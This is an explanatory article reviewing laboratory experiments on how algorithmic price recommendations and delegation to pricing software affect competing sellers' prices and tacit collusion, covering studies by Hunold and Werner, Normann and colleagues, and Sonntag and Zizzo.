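# How algorithmic advice changes competitive decisions: experiments on whether people follow price and market recommendations

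## What is algorithmic advice to a competitor, and how is its effect measured?

Algorithmic advice is a price, quantity or bid that software suggests to a person, who may accept, change or ignore it. Hotels, landlords and people who let out a spare room all receive such suggestions. When the recipient has competitors, the advice affects them too. A hotel that raises its rates on a recommendation changes what the hotel across the street can profitably charge, and that hotel's manager may well be getting recommendations from the same supplier.

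Economists and psychologists study algorithmic advice to competitors with experiments in which people play the role of competing firms for real money. Some participants see a recommendation on the screen and others don't. Participants usually respond to the advice but don't fully follow it, and advice designed to raise prices has raised them in some experiments and lowered them in others. The question is also a legal one. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, cite the case of RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords.

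### Advice, delegation, and software that prices on its own

Software gives a hotel manager advice when it suggests a room rate and leaves her to set the price. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) studies managers in this position.

Under delegation, a person hands the decision to software and cannot change it while the arrangement lasts. The nearest everyday case is Airbnb's Smart Pricing, which adjusts a host's nightly price automatically with demand, according to Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023). Hosts can still override it by entering a custom price for a given night, so real delegation tends to be looser than the definition. Laboratory versions are stricter. In Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants who delegated had to keep the algorithm's prices until that run of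 the game was over.

Software can also set prices without a person deciding each time whether to use them. Normann and colleagues mention a large e-commerce firm whose algorithms set prices by default and whose staff can only overwrite them. Much of the worry about algorithmic collusion comes from simulations of this arrangement, in which self-learning programs price against each other and end up charging well above the competitive level. We can learn little about advice from those simulations, because they leave out the person who decides whether to charge the suggested price.

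### A price game with two sellers

Many of the pricing experiments use some form of price competition, or Bertrand competition, in which sellers name prices and the cheapest gets the customers. Suppose two sellers offer the same product to 100 buyers, each of whom will pay up to 10 for one unit. Production costs nothing, prices are whole numbers, and the sellers choose at the same time. If both charge 10, they split the buyers and earn 500 each. This is the monopoly level, because no other pair of prices earns them more in total. But if one seller drops to 9 while the other stays at 10, the cheaper seller gets all 100 buyers and earns 900. The price of 9 is the best response to 10, meaning the choice that earns a player the most given what the others do.

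So a price of 10 will not survive if the sellers meet only once. The same temptation exists at 9, where dropping to 8 turns 450 into 800, and at every price down to 3, where dropping to 2 turns 150 into 200. It runs out at 2. Each seller then earns 100, and charging 1 instead would also earn 100. Both sellers charging 2 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. (Both at 1 and both at 0 qualify as well. With finer price steps all three sit close to zero.)

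Real sellers meet again, and that changes the arithmetic. Let d be the probability that another round follows the current one. Experimenters end the game at random so that nobody can plan around a known last round, and one such run against the same opponents is a supergame. Suppose each seller charges 10 as long as the other does, and both drop to 0 for good once anyone undercuts. A seller who holds the price expects to earn

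500 + 500d + 500d² + … = 500/(1 − d).

A seller who undercuts earns 900 once and nothing afterwards. A seller who holds the price earns 500 each round, or 500/(1 − d) on average over the game, where d is the probability of another round. Holding the price is at least as profitable as undercutting when 500/(1 − d) ≥ 900, or d ≥ 4/9. At d = 4/9, the game lasts 1.8 rounds on average, so holding the price also earns 900.

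Tacit collusion is when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The low-price rounds that follow an undercut are called a punishment phase. Permanent punishment is the harshest kind. If the sellers instead go to 0 for a single round and then return to 10, undercutting gains 400 today and costs 500 in the next round, if there is one, so holding the price is worthwhile only if d is at least 4/5. Normann and colleagues used a smaller market of the same type, with 60 buyers who pay up to 4. Each seller earns 120 by sharing that market at 4, or 180 by undercutting to 3. Against permanent punishment, holding the price is worthwhile if d is at least 1/3. Their algorithm punished for only one round, at a price of 1, which raises the threshold to 2/3. They set d at 0.95, far above both thresholds.

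Passing this test makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. In the example with 100 buyers, once d reaches 4/9, the sellers could use the same threat to hold any price from 3 to 10, or they could charge 0 forever. The arithmetic does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, so sellers who cannot talk to each other have to guess.

In quantity competition, also known as Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. Firms collude by producing less than the equilibrium quantity, which keeps the price higher for all of them.

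### Why advice that binds nobody could still matter

A recommendation doesn't change these payoffs. It adds no buyers, and a seller can ignore it without penalty. But it could still affect prices, and it can do so in more ways in a market than in a quiz.

Most obviously, advice can change a decision by providing information. Airbnb bases its price tips on a listing's location and amenities, its past bookings and the latest prices in the area, so a host who has never checked the neighbours' rates learns something from them. This effect doesn't depend on having rivals, and would work equally well for a monopolist or someone guessing how many coins are in a jar. In laboratory markets, advice often has less information to add, because the experimenters explain in advance how prices determine profits, but it can still supply strategy. Rebholz and colleagues, for instance, had their software calculate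 each firm's best response to what its competitors had done in the previous round, which few participants would work out in their heads.

Advice may also give rivals a common price to aim at. Two sellers who could hold any price from 3 to 10 need to coordinate on one, and showing both a recommendation of 10 helps them do so. This depends on shared advice, where every competitor sees the same recommendation. Rebholz and colleagues point out that individualized advice, a separate recommendation for each competitor that the others do not see, cannot coordinate rivals in the same way.

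A recommendation can also change a seller's decision by changing what she believes about her rival. Suppose she thinks that, with probability q, her rival is loyal and will hold 10 for as long as she does, but drop to 0 for good if she undercuts. Otherwise the rival is disloyal and will charge 9 immediately, and after that round both sellers will charge 0. If d is 1/2, holding 10 is worth 1,000 to her against a loyal rival and nothing against a disloyal one. Charging 9 is worth 900 against a loyal rival and 450 against a disloyal one. Holding is the better choice only if q is at least 9/11, or about 82%. A seller who puts q at 70% will undercut, but she will hold if a shared recommendation raises her estimate to 90%, even if it contains no information about the buyers.

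When d is 0.95, holding 10 against a loyal rival is worth 10,000 and her best alternative is a safe 800 from charging 8, so a much lower belief that the rival is loyal, 8%, is enough. By this reasoning, collusive advice should easily raise prices in most laboratory games, and Normann and colleagues did predict that access to a collusive algorithm would raise them.

But beliefs about a rival can also lead her to undercut the recommended price. If she expects her rival to keep charging the recommended 10 whatever she does, her best response is to charge 9 in every round, which earns her 900 each time. A recommendation encourages undercutting if it persuades people that their rivals will follow it but not that those rivals will retaliate. When a person's result depends on nobody else, a recommendation can't work through beliefs about rivals or by providing a common target.

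### Measuring reliance

Researchers have several measures of how far people rely on advice, and the measures can disagree about the same seller.

The adoption rate is the share of people who choose to use the software when given the option. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, participants made this choice at the start of each supergame. A participant who delegates is committed to the software's decisions, but one who signs up for recommendations can still override every one of them, so a high adoption rate for recommendations does not mean that people follow them.

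Distance from the advice is the absolute gap between the recommended choice and the actual one, though some studies keep the sign. This simple measure can mislead when the advice reacts to the players' choices. In the experiment by Rebholz and colleagues, the software computed its recommendations from the previous round's quantities, so by design the advice and the participants' choices moved toward the same equilibrium. The distance between them would have shrunk somewhat even if the participants had ignored the advice.

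The pass-on rate is how much a seller's price rises when the recommended price rises by one unit. If the recommendation rises from 5 to 10 and the seller's price rises from 5 to 7, the pass-on rate is 2/5, or 0.4. A seller who always charges 2 less than the recommendation has a pass-on rate of 1 but never charges the recommended price. A seller who charges 10 every round has a pass-on rate of 0 but appears to follow the recommendation whenever it is 10.

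Psychologists mostly use the weight of advice. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that a person moves from their initial choice towards a recommendation. A seller who planned to charge 6, sees a recommendation of 10 and settles on 8 has moved 2 of the 4 units, a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and copying it gives 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 when the adviser was described in ways that suggested low, neutral and high quality. When people estimate a fact, a weight of about 0.5 is sensible because the average of two independent guesses is usually more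 accurate than either one. By that standard, most people give advice too little weight. There is no such standard for prices in a competitive market, because the right weight depends on what rivals do with their own advice.

The measure also requires an answer given before the advice. Experiments that show the seller the recommended price before she has named her own don't collect one, so market studies rely on the other measures.

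An average weight on advice can hide large differences in how individuals respond to it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) gives 0.3 as the typical mean and repeats an older warning that such a mean could come from a mixture of people who copy the advice and people who disregard it, rather than from people who each move 30% of the way. This difference may matter little in an estimation task, but it decides the outcome in a price war. Suppose two sellers both meant to charge 6 and both see a recommendation of 10. If each moves halfway, buyers pay 8. If one copies the advice and the other disregards it, the average weight is still 0.5, but the prices are 10 and 6, so every buyer goes to the cheaper seller and pays 6, the same as without the advice. The seller who copied the advice earns nothing, and the other earns twice what she would have earned if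 both had charged 6.

### Measuring the effect on the market

Because of this, reliance cannot be used to measure the effect on prices. Experimenters measure that effect by randomly assigning people to markets with or without advice and comparing the market price (the lowest price on offer), total output, or profits. Participants in the same market influence one another, so the number of participants overstates the amount of independent evidence. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants who met only within groups of ten, giving 30 independent groups across three versions of the game. Rebholz and colleagues had 129 participants in 43 markets of three.

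Many of these studies are preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. Readers can therefore distinguish predictions from patterns noticed afterwards and see where the researchers departed from their plan. Rebholz and colleagues, for example, published a list of their deviations with their results.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

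Before economists tested advice in markets, psychologists had spent years studying whether people discount advice because it comes from software. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as the success of business students, then to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or their own (in one of the five studies, another participant's) would determine their bonus. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90–97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Algorithm aversion, giving advice less weight because it comes from software, takes its name from this work.

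People are less averse to using an algorithm when they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), offered 288 people a model that predicted students' test scores. When they had to take its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could make adjustments changed the forecasts by 4.7 percentiles on average. This is close to the contrast between delegation and advice, which is a reason to expect sellers to accept advice more readily than they delegate the decision.

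*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. Participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest because, as Logg and colleagues note, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model err mostly chose it over the human.

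Later reviews found that whether people prefer AI depends on the task. Qin, Zhou and colleagues, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), pooled more than 160 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a personal touch. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of predicting a product's sales, a task close to pricing. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a slight aversion to AI on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which they describe as strongly dependent on context and changing quickly.

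The classic experiments are of limited use here because nobody in them had a rival. A forecaster who rejects good advice is making a mistake. But a seller who rejects a recommended price of 10 may distrust the software, or she may trust it completely, expect her competitor to follow it, and charge 9 to undercut him. Normann and colleagues make the same point about adoption, that declining to use a collusive algorithm can be a profitable way to undercut competitors.

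## Does giving all sellers the same advice to keep prices high raise prices?

Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested this in a laboratory market where three competing sellers saw the same recommended price before every decision. The recommendations came from one of two algorithms designed to raise the sellers' joint profits. Hunold and Werner expected both algorithms to raise prices, but neither did on average. One raised prices in some markets and lowered them in others, and the other lowered prices.

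### The market

Between February 2020 and August 2021, 162 people at the University of Düsseldorf acted as sellers in three-seller markets. A computer simulated 30 buyers, each willing to pay up to 10 for one unit. The sellers had no costs and simultaneously chose whole-number prices from 1 to 10. The cheapest seller served all 30 buyers, and sellers who tied for cheapest split them.

If all three sellers charge 10, each earns 100. A seller who drops to 9 while the others stay at 10 earns 270. A seller earns more by undercutting any shared price above 1, so 1 is the competitive price.

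After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Everyone played three supergames of 27, 8 and 18 rounds, with new opponents in each. Participants earned €10.73 on average, plus a fee for showing up. Hunold and Werner chose three sellers because earlier experiments had found that tacit collusion is hard to sustain with more than two, so advice could make a difference.

A third of the participants set prices without advice, and the rest received recommendations from one of the two algorithms. The instructions, reprinted in Hunold and Werner's online appendix, explained that all three firms saw the same recommendation, that the algorithm aimed to maximize the firms' total profits across all rounds, and that each firm could charge a different price. A quiz question checked that participants understood the algorithm's aim. Participants were not told how the algorithm produced its recommendations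 and had to work it out from experience, as users of commercial pricing software usually do.

Everyone already knew what the buyers would pay, so the recommendation could affect prices only by giving the sellers a common price to aim at or by changing what they expected of one another. Nobody could decline to receive the advice, and Normann and colleagues warn that ignoring the choice to adopt an algorithm may exaggerate the risk of collusion.

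### Two ways to recommend a high price

The first algorithm, RecTheory, follows the textbook account of how sellers sustain collusion. It starts by recommending a price of 10 and continues to do so as long as all three sellers charge it. If any seller charges a different price, it recommends 1 to everyone for the next three rounds, then returns to 10 regardless of what the sellers charged in those rounds.

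The punishment phase has to last three rounds because a shorter one would not deter undercutting. A seller who drops to 9 earns 270 instead of 100, a gain of 170. In each punishment round she earns 10 instead of 100, a loss of 90. Later rounds may never happen, so she discounts them by d, the probability of another round. A punishment phase of T rounds deters her if

90(d + d² + … + d^T) ≥ 170.

With d at 0.95, one round of punishment costs her 85.5 in expectation and two rounds cost 166.7, just less than she gained. Three rounds cost 243.9, enough to outweigh the gain. (The appendix gives the sum d + d² + d³ as 2.59. The correct figure is 2.71, but the conclusion is the same.) With three rounds, following RecTheory is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that a seller who expects the other two to follow the advice does best by following it herself. This is also true during the punishment rounds,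 since anyone who charges more than 1 while the others charge 1 sells nothing.

The second algorithm, RecSoft, is more forgiving. It also starts by recommending 10, then bases each recommendation only on the previous round's prices. If all three sellers charged the same price, it recommends 10. Otherwise, it recommends the lowest of the three prices. For example, after prices of 10, 10 and 9, it recommends 9. If all three sellers then charge 9, it recommends 10 again.

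Hunold and Werner had reason to think that recommending a milder punishment might work better, because people in earlier experiments had seldom used the harsh punishments described in textbooks and had often copied the other player's last move. Sellers might be more willing to carry out a mild punishment, and so more likely to believe that their rivals would too.

RecSoft's punishment is weak because it costs the undercutter far less than she gains. She gains 170 by charging 9. In the next round the algorithm recommends 9, and if everyone follows, she earns 90 instead of 100. That loss of 10 is worth 9.5 after discounting, so her net gain is 160.5.

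She can then undercut her rivals again. With the recommendation at 9, charging 8 earns her 240 instead of 90. If she expects her rivals to keep following the advice, another cut is profitable at every recommendation down to 5, where charging 4 gains her 70 immediately and costs her 57 in the next round. At a recommendation of 4, another cut is unprofitable because it gains her 50 and costs her 66.5. Sellers can't make these repeated cuts under RecTheory because its recommendation falls straight to 1, the lowest price they can charge.

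### Sellers followed the advice part of the way

Under both algorithms, the most common choice was to charge exactly the recommended price, but many sellers did not. Hunold and Werner estimate a pass-on rate of 0.22 for RecSoft and 0.57 for RecTheory. By the third supergame, the rates were 0.31 and 0.46, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. By then, 97% of participants had seen the algorithm recommend a price of 1 at least once.

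These rates probably overstate how much the advice influenced sellers. Both algorithms react to past prices, so the recommendation and sellers' prices can fall together even if everyone ignores the advice. When Hunold and Werner accounted for each seller's own previous two prices, the average pass-on rate for the two algorithms fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

The first round gives cleaner evidence because the algorithm had no past prices to react to. Every seller who received advice was told to charge 10. Market prices in that round were higher with advice than without it. The difference was statistically significant under RecTheory (p < 0.05) and just missed the 5% threshold under RecSoft (p = 0.052). A shared recommendation can therefore raise prices, at least for one round.

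On average, sellers charged 3.55 less than the recommended price when it was 10 and 1.77 more when it was lower. The direction of these differences is weak evidence that people resist extreme advice, because prices had to be between 1 and 10. Sellers who disagreed with a recommendation at either limit could move their price in only one direction.

Based on the estimates in the appendix to Hunold and Werner, sellers charged about 8.4 on average when RecTheory recommended 10, and about 3.6 when it recommended 1. When RecSoft recommended 10, they charged only about 4.4. The same recommendation led to very different prices, depending on what the algorithm had done in earlier rounds.

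### What happened to market prices

Buyers pay the lowest price on offer, so if one of three sellers charges less than advised, the market price is low even when the other two follow the advice. Hunold and Werner rotated participants within groups of nine between supergames, which gives six independent groups for each version of the game. The table shows how the average market price varied across those groups.

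| Average market price | No advice | RecTheory | RecSoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Median group | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Highest group | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |
| Variance across groups | 0.65 | 4.85 | 0.34 |

Sellers without advice were already doing fairly well. Their median price was 4.42, far above the competitive price of 1, even though there were three of them and they could not talk. An adviser in this market can therefore hurt sellers as well as help them.

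RecTheory had no detectable effect on the average (p = 0.818). The estimate is a rise of 0.44 (standard error 0.90), but with so few groups, the experiment could have missed a sizeable change in either direction. Averages varied far more among groups with RecTheory than among groups without advice, and this difference in spread is statistically significant. With RecTheory, the highest group average was nearly 8, which no group without advice reached, and the lowest was below 1.5.

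A simple calculation shows why RecTheory might split markets in this way. If all three sellers charge 10 in every round, the market price stays at 10. If one seller charges 9 whenever the recommendation is 10, and everyone otherwise follows the recommendations, the market price runs 9, 1, 1, 1 and then repeats. The average is 3, well below what sellers achieved without advice. In theory, the threat of three rounds at 1 keeps collusion stable, but it lowers the average price if sellers keep triggering it.

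In the first round, at least one of the three sellers deviated from the recommended price of 10 in 86.1% of the markets with advice. Many sellers may still have followed the advice, since one deviation was enough for a market to be counted. If sellers chose independently, the figure implies that about 52% of them charged 10.

A 52% chance that each rival will hold at 10 is far too low, though, for a seller to trust RecTheory. Suppose she expects any rival who undercuts to charge 9, and the market to return to 10 after a punishment phase. Charging 8 guarantees her 240. If both rivals hold at 10, charging 8 gains her 140 now but costs her 243.9 in punishment, so holding leaves her 103.9 better off. If either rival undercuts, the punishment will follow whatever she does, and holding loses her the 240. She should therefore hold only if she thinks there is at least a 70% chance that both rivals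 will. When each holds with a probability of 52%, that chance is 27%. Undercutting in the first round was therefore a sensible response to how other sellers behaved, even for a seller who understood the advice perfectly.

After the first punishment phase, the market price stabilized in the groups with above-median prices. In the groups below the median, sellers undercut again when the recommendation returned to 10, the algorithm recommended another three rounds at 1, and the market price repeatedly rose sharply and collapsed. Prices in these groups stayed low in the second and third supergames, even though the participants were by then facing new opponents.

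Prices averaged about 1.5 units lower with RecSoft than without advice (p < 0.05). Even the RecSoft group with the highest prices charged less than the median group without advice. RecSoft's recommendations averaged 5.40 and RecTheory's 5.94, which is not a significant difference, so lower recommendations do not explain the lower prices.

Prices fell because sellers repeatedly undercut the recommendation. After the opening round, the average recommendation dropped to 5.33, which still left room to undercut. When sellers undercut it, the algorithm recommended the new lowest price next, and they undercut that too. In the first supergame, the recommendation stayed below 10 for an average of 5.44 rounds after the first deviation. The "soft" punishment therefore lasted longer than the harsh one, which always ended after three rounds.

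Many markets ended up with all three sellers charging 1. Because the prices match, RecSoft treats this as agreement and recommends 10 again. By then the recommendation had little effect. When RecSoft recommended more than 5, the most common gap between the advice and the price was 9, meaning that sellers saw a recommendation of 10 and charged 1. A seller who raises her price earns nothing unless both of the others raise theirs too, and she has already seen a recommendation of 10 fail to keep prices high.

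Hunold and Werner also ran two smaller versions with 36 participants each. In one, the algorithm recommended 10 in every round, regardless of what sellers did. In the other, it punished undercutting by recommending 1 for a single round, which is too short to be a deterrent. Prices in both were similar to those without advice. These versions are too small to settle much, but they suggest that recommending 10 without an effective punishment does little harm to sellers. RecSoft was the only one of the four algorithms that recommended prices between 1 and 10, and the only one that lowered the average price.

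### Does willingness to punish explain the split?

Hunold and Werner examined whether the sellers' own attitudes could explain the results. At the end of the session, participants rated how willing they were to punish unfair behaviour even if doing so left them worse off, a trait economists call negative reciprocity. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, averaged them over the three sellers in each market, and compared the averages with market prices.

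Markets whose sellers were more willing to punish had lower prices without advice, but higher prices with it. At the lowest score for willingness to punish, the estimated price was 2.4 units lower with RecTheory than without advice, and 5.5 units lower with RecSoft. At the highest score, the estimated price was 2.1 units higher with RecTheory and 1.3 units higher with RecSoft, but neither increase was statistically significant.

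Hunold and Werner suggest that sellers who are eager to punish may get stuck in price wars because they have no agreed way to end them, and that the algorithm provides one. But they suggest that sellers who would have let a small undercut pass may, with the algorithm, enter a punishment phase they would never have started and fail to get out of it. This interpretation is plausible and fits the fact that groups without advice did better than the worst groups with RecTheory.

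But the evidence for it is weak. Hunold and Werner call the analysis exploratory, and the appendix shows that they examined six traits: negative reciprocity, positive reciprocity, patience, risk-taking, trust and altruism. With two algorithms, that gave twelve chances for a relationship to appear by luck. RecTheory also seemed to help impatient sellers and hurt patient ones, but that pattern disappeared by the third supergame. The pattern for negative reciprocity was still present in the third supergame, though the estimates were less precise.

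Participants also answered the questionnaire after playing, so repeatedly being undercut or undercutting others could have changed how they felt about punishing people. The average answer was 0.52 among those who played with RecSoft and 0.64 among those who played without advice. This difference may be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would worry about. The estimates at the bottom of the scale describe markets in which all three sellers gave the lowest possible answer, which must be rare.

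Negative reciprocity doesn't explain much of the variation in prices either. Hunold and Werner put the share at about 10.5%, but that figure includes differences between rounds and supergames, and the effects of the algorithms themselves. The algorithm alone explains 5.2% of the variation, and adding negative reciprocity raises this to 6.8%. Hunold and Werner suggest that a provider who knew its customers' characteristics could aim collusive advice at the sellers most likely to sustain it, but these results would give a provider little idea whom to choose. A better test would measure the trait beforehand and put willing and unwilling punishers in separate markets.

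### Announcements and requests from people

In 1990, Holt and Davis published an experiment in which sellers could suggest prices to their competitors through non-binding announcements before setting their own. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, count it among several studies with the same pattern: prices start higher than they would without announcements, then fall to about the level they would have reached anyway, or slightly above it. The first-round jump under RecTheory and RecSoft looks much like the start of that pattern.

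Harrington and colleagues ran their own experiment with 242 students at Chapman University in California. The competitive price in their market was 54 or 55, and the price that maximized joint profit was 102. With three sellers, announcements barely changed the average price, which was 56.3 without them and 57.7 with them. With two identical sellers, announcements raised prices by about 10 in the second half of the game, though the estimates varied with the method. Results again differed between pairs, with five of the twelve settling on high, identical prices and another five staying near the competitive level.

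Harrington and colleagues attribute the difference between markets of two and three sellers to what each seller has to believe. With two, a seller who announces a high price only has to convince one rival that she means it. With three, the second seller may believe her but doubt that the third does, in which case raising his own price would be a mistake. When participants could chat freely in writing for a minute before each round, they coordinated on high prices even in markets of four.

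A shared algorithm does not remove this difficulty. The sellers in Hunold and Werner's experiment knew that their rivals had seen the same recommendation, but not whether they would follow it. In a chat, a seller can ask the others whether they intend to follow it, and they can promise to do so.

Recommendations have worked better outside markets. Hunold and Werner cite a 2010 experiment by Duffy and Feltovich as evidence that they help people coordinate in games with correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal and does best by following it as long as the others follow theirs, as drivers do at a traffic light. RecTheory meets this condition. But a driver who runs a red light is likely to be hit, whereas a seller who ignores a recommendation of 10 earns 270 before she suffers any consequences. RecSoft doesn't meet the condition, because a seller earns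 more by ignoring it even when everyone else follows it.

The clearest evidence that a plain request can work comes from an experiment in which firms chose how much to produce instead of what price to charge. *Institutional authority and collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2015) tested whether managers who defer to their boss would collude after an informal nudge, with the experimenters acting as the boss. Participants played 24 rounds in fixed groups of two or four firms. Some read in their instructions that they were entirely free to choose any quantity, but were then asked to produce their share of the monopoly output, which was 24.8 units each with two firms and 12.4 with four. They received one reminder halfway through.

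Firms produced less when the experimenters asked them to, and lower output raises the price. Sonntag and Zizzo report that average total output was 82.5 units without the request and 73.1 with it in markets of four firms, and 65.9 and 58.5 in markets of two. With the request, output was below the Nash equilibrium (79.2 for four firms, 66 for two) but well above the monopoly output of 49.5. These participants, too, followed the advice only partially. Just 14% of choices in markets of four, and 9% in markets of two, matched the request exactly.

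Some of this was probably obedience. When the experimenters made the request privately, so that nobody knew what the others had been asked to do, output still fell, though by less and not always significantly. In another version, they explained that everyone would earn the most by complying. This roughly doubled the share of choices that matched the request, to 30% and 22%, but did not change total output.

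The effect also shrank with time. In markets of four, the request lowered output by 13.5 units over the first six rounds but by only 3 over the last six, mostly because firms without a request produced less as they gained experience. So part of the request's effect was to make participants produce less sooner than they would have learned to anyway.

A polite request from the experimenter raised prices among four firms in Sonntag and Zizzo's experiment, but an algorithm with a credible threat didn't raise them among three sellers in Hunold and Werner's. Respect for the experimenter may explain part of the difference, but the two markets also differ in what happens to a firm that complies when a rival doesn't. In Sonntag and Zizzo's market, each firm earns about 613 per round if all four produce the requested amount. If one firm instead produces its best response, 30.9 units, it earns about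 955, or 56% more, and the three that still comply earn about 383 each. In Hunold and Werner's market, a seller who undercuts by one unit earns 170% more than she would by complying, and the two who keep their price at 10 earn nothing.

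## What happens when sellers can refuse, override or hand over to the software?

Sellers in Hunold and Werner's experiment could ignore the recommendations, but they could not switch them off or let the algorithm set the price. Normann and colleagues gave sellers both options. Their algorithm keeps the price at the monopoly level whenever both sellers let it set prices. By the last supergame, average prices were lower than in markets without software. The difference was larger, and the evidence for it stronger, when the software gave advice than when it set the price.

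### Three versions of one market

The market was the small one described earlier, with two sellers, 60 buyers who would pay up to 4, and a 95% chance of another round. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and played five supergames, each against a new opponent.

A hundred participants set their own prices throughout. Another hundred could delegate pricing to the algorithm for a whole supergame at a time. Those who did still clicked through every round, so delegating saved no time. The last hundred could sign up for advice. If they did, the algorithm's price appeared in the entry field each round, and they could accept it or type in another.

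Normann and colleagues told participants that the algorithm aimed to maximize their profit over the whole supergame, that it used the previous round's prices, and that rivals could not exploit it. They did not give its exact rule, but everyone played 15 unpaid practice rounds against it, including participants who would have no access to it. Those participants were not told what they were facing.

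Before choosing, participants also saw average profits from an earlier experiment. Sellers earned 2,120 each when both used the algorithm and 1,313 each when neither did. When only one used it, that seller earned 1,190 and the rival earned 1,577. On these figures, a seller can expect to earn more with the algorithm if she thinks there is at least an 18.5% chance that her rival will use it too, so participants had good reason to adopt it. Normann and colleagues describe their design as giving collusion every opportunity to succeed.

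### The rule the algorithm learned

The algorithm came from Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, who trained it by self-play, letting programs set prices against one another in a simulated version of the market. He used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Here, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With six possible prices for each seller there are 36 situations, and with six prices to choose from in each, the program keeps a table of 216 estimates. Each one is a guess at the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After every round, the program revises the estimate it has just used:

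new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, a, was about 0.027 for the settings Werner chose, so a single round barely changes an estimate. The program charges random prices almost all the time at first, then less and less often as training goes on. Werner stopped the training once the best price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

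He ran 10 million of these simulations for two sellers, with different learning rates and different amounts of random experimentation. To choose one program, he favoured those that earned high profits in all 36 situations and marked them down for leaving money on the table. The 100 programs that scored best had all learned the same rule:

- If both sellers charged 4 in the last round, charge 4.
- If both sellers charged 1 in the last round, charge 4.
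- Otherwise, charge 1.

The algorithm opens with a price of 4, so two sellers who both delegate share the market at 4 for the entire supergame. If a rival undercuts by charging 3, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round. If the rival also charges 1 in that round, the algorithm goes back to 4. Economists call this rule win-stay lose-shift.

The punishment phase lasts one round if the rival also charges 1, but it can last much longer if the rival doesn't. If the rival stays at 3 while the algorithm charges 1, the prices differ, so the algorithm charges 1 again. RecTheory, by contrast, returned to the monopoly price after three rounds whatever the sellers had done. Win-stay lose-shift also does not sustain partial collusion. Two sellers who both charge 3 earn 90 each, three times what they would earn at 1, but the rule still sets the next price at 1.

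When the algorithm plays against a copy of itself, none of this matters, because both copies switch to a price of 1 together and then back to 4 together. When people are involved, the return to 4 depends on someone choosing to charge exactly 1.

### Most sellers used it, but fewer over time

Adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, depending on the supergame and the version. In the first supergame, 70% of participants delegated when they could, and 86% signed up for advice. By the last supergame, these shares had fallen to 47% and 77%. More people accepted software they could override, which agrees with what Dietvorst and colleagues found for forecasts.

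When sellers could delegate pricing to the algorithm, one seller used it and the other set prices herself in about half of all markets. When the algorithm offered advice instead, both sellers signed up in 62–72% of markets.

Sellers found it easier to recognize a rival who had delegated than one who was receiving advice. After each supergame, participants estimated the probability that their opponent had used the algorithm, and earned more for accurate estimates. When the algorithm could set prices for sellers, the average estimate was 81% if the opponent had delegated and 38% if not. When it gave advice instead, the averages were 59% if the opponent had used it and 46% if not. A seller who overrides her recommendations looks much like a seller without any, so signing up for advice does little to reassure a rival.

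### Prices rose without the software

| Average market price | No software | Delegation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supergame | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Last supergame | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Participants without software learned to collude. Their average price rose from 2.52 to 3.12, on a scale where 4 is the monopoly price. With advice from the software, prices started lower and hardly changed. Delegation raised prices at first, but they later fell.

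In the last supergame, prices with advice were 0.90 lower than without software. That difference is significant both in a regression and in a simpler test that ranks the average prices of the independent groups (p = 0.002). Prices with delegation were 0.40 lower, which is significant in the regression (p < 0.05) but not in the rank test (p = 0.11). Each version had only ten groups, so the effect of delegation in the last supergame is uncertain.

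In the first supergame, the average first-round price was 0.92 higher with either kind of access to the algorithm than without it, similar to the early jump Hunold and Werner found when the software recommended 10. In the second round, prices fell by between 0.5 and 1 among sellers with access, while sellers without it kept roughly the same price. By the fifth supergame, sellers without the algorithm were starting at about the same price as those with it.

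The effect of delegation depended on how many sellers in a market used it. Profits and adoption rates imply that in the first supergame both sellers delegated in 24 of the 50 markets, one did in 22, and neither did in four. The price stayed at 4 where both delegated. Where only one did, it averaged 2.51, almost exactly the price without software, so the early rise in prices came entirely from markets where both sellers delegated.

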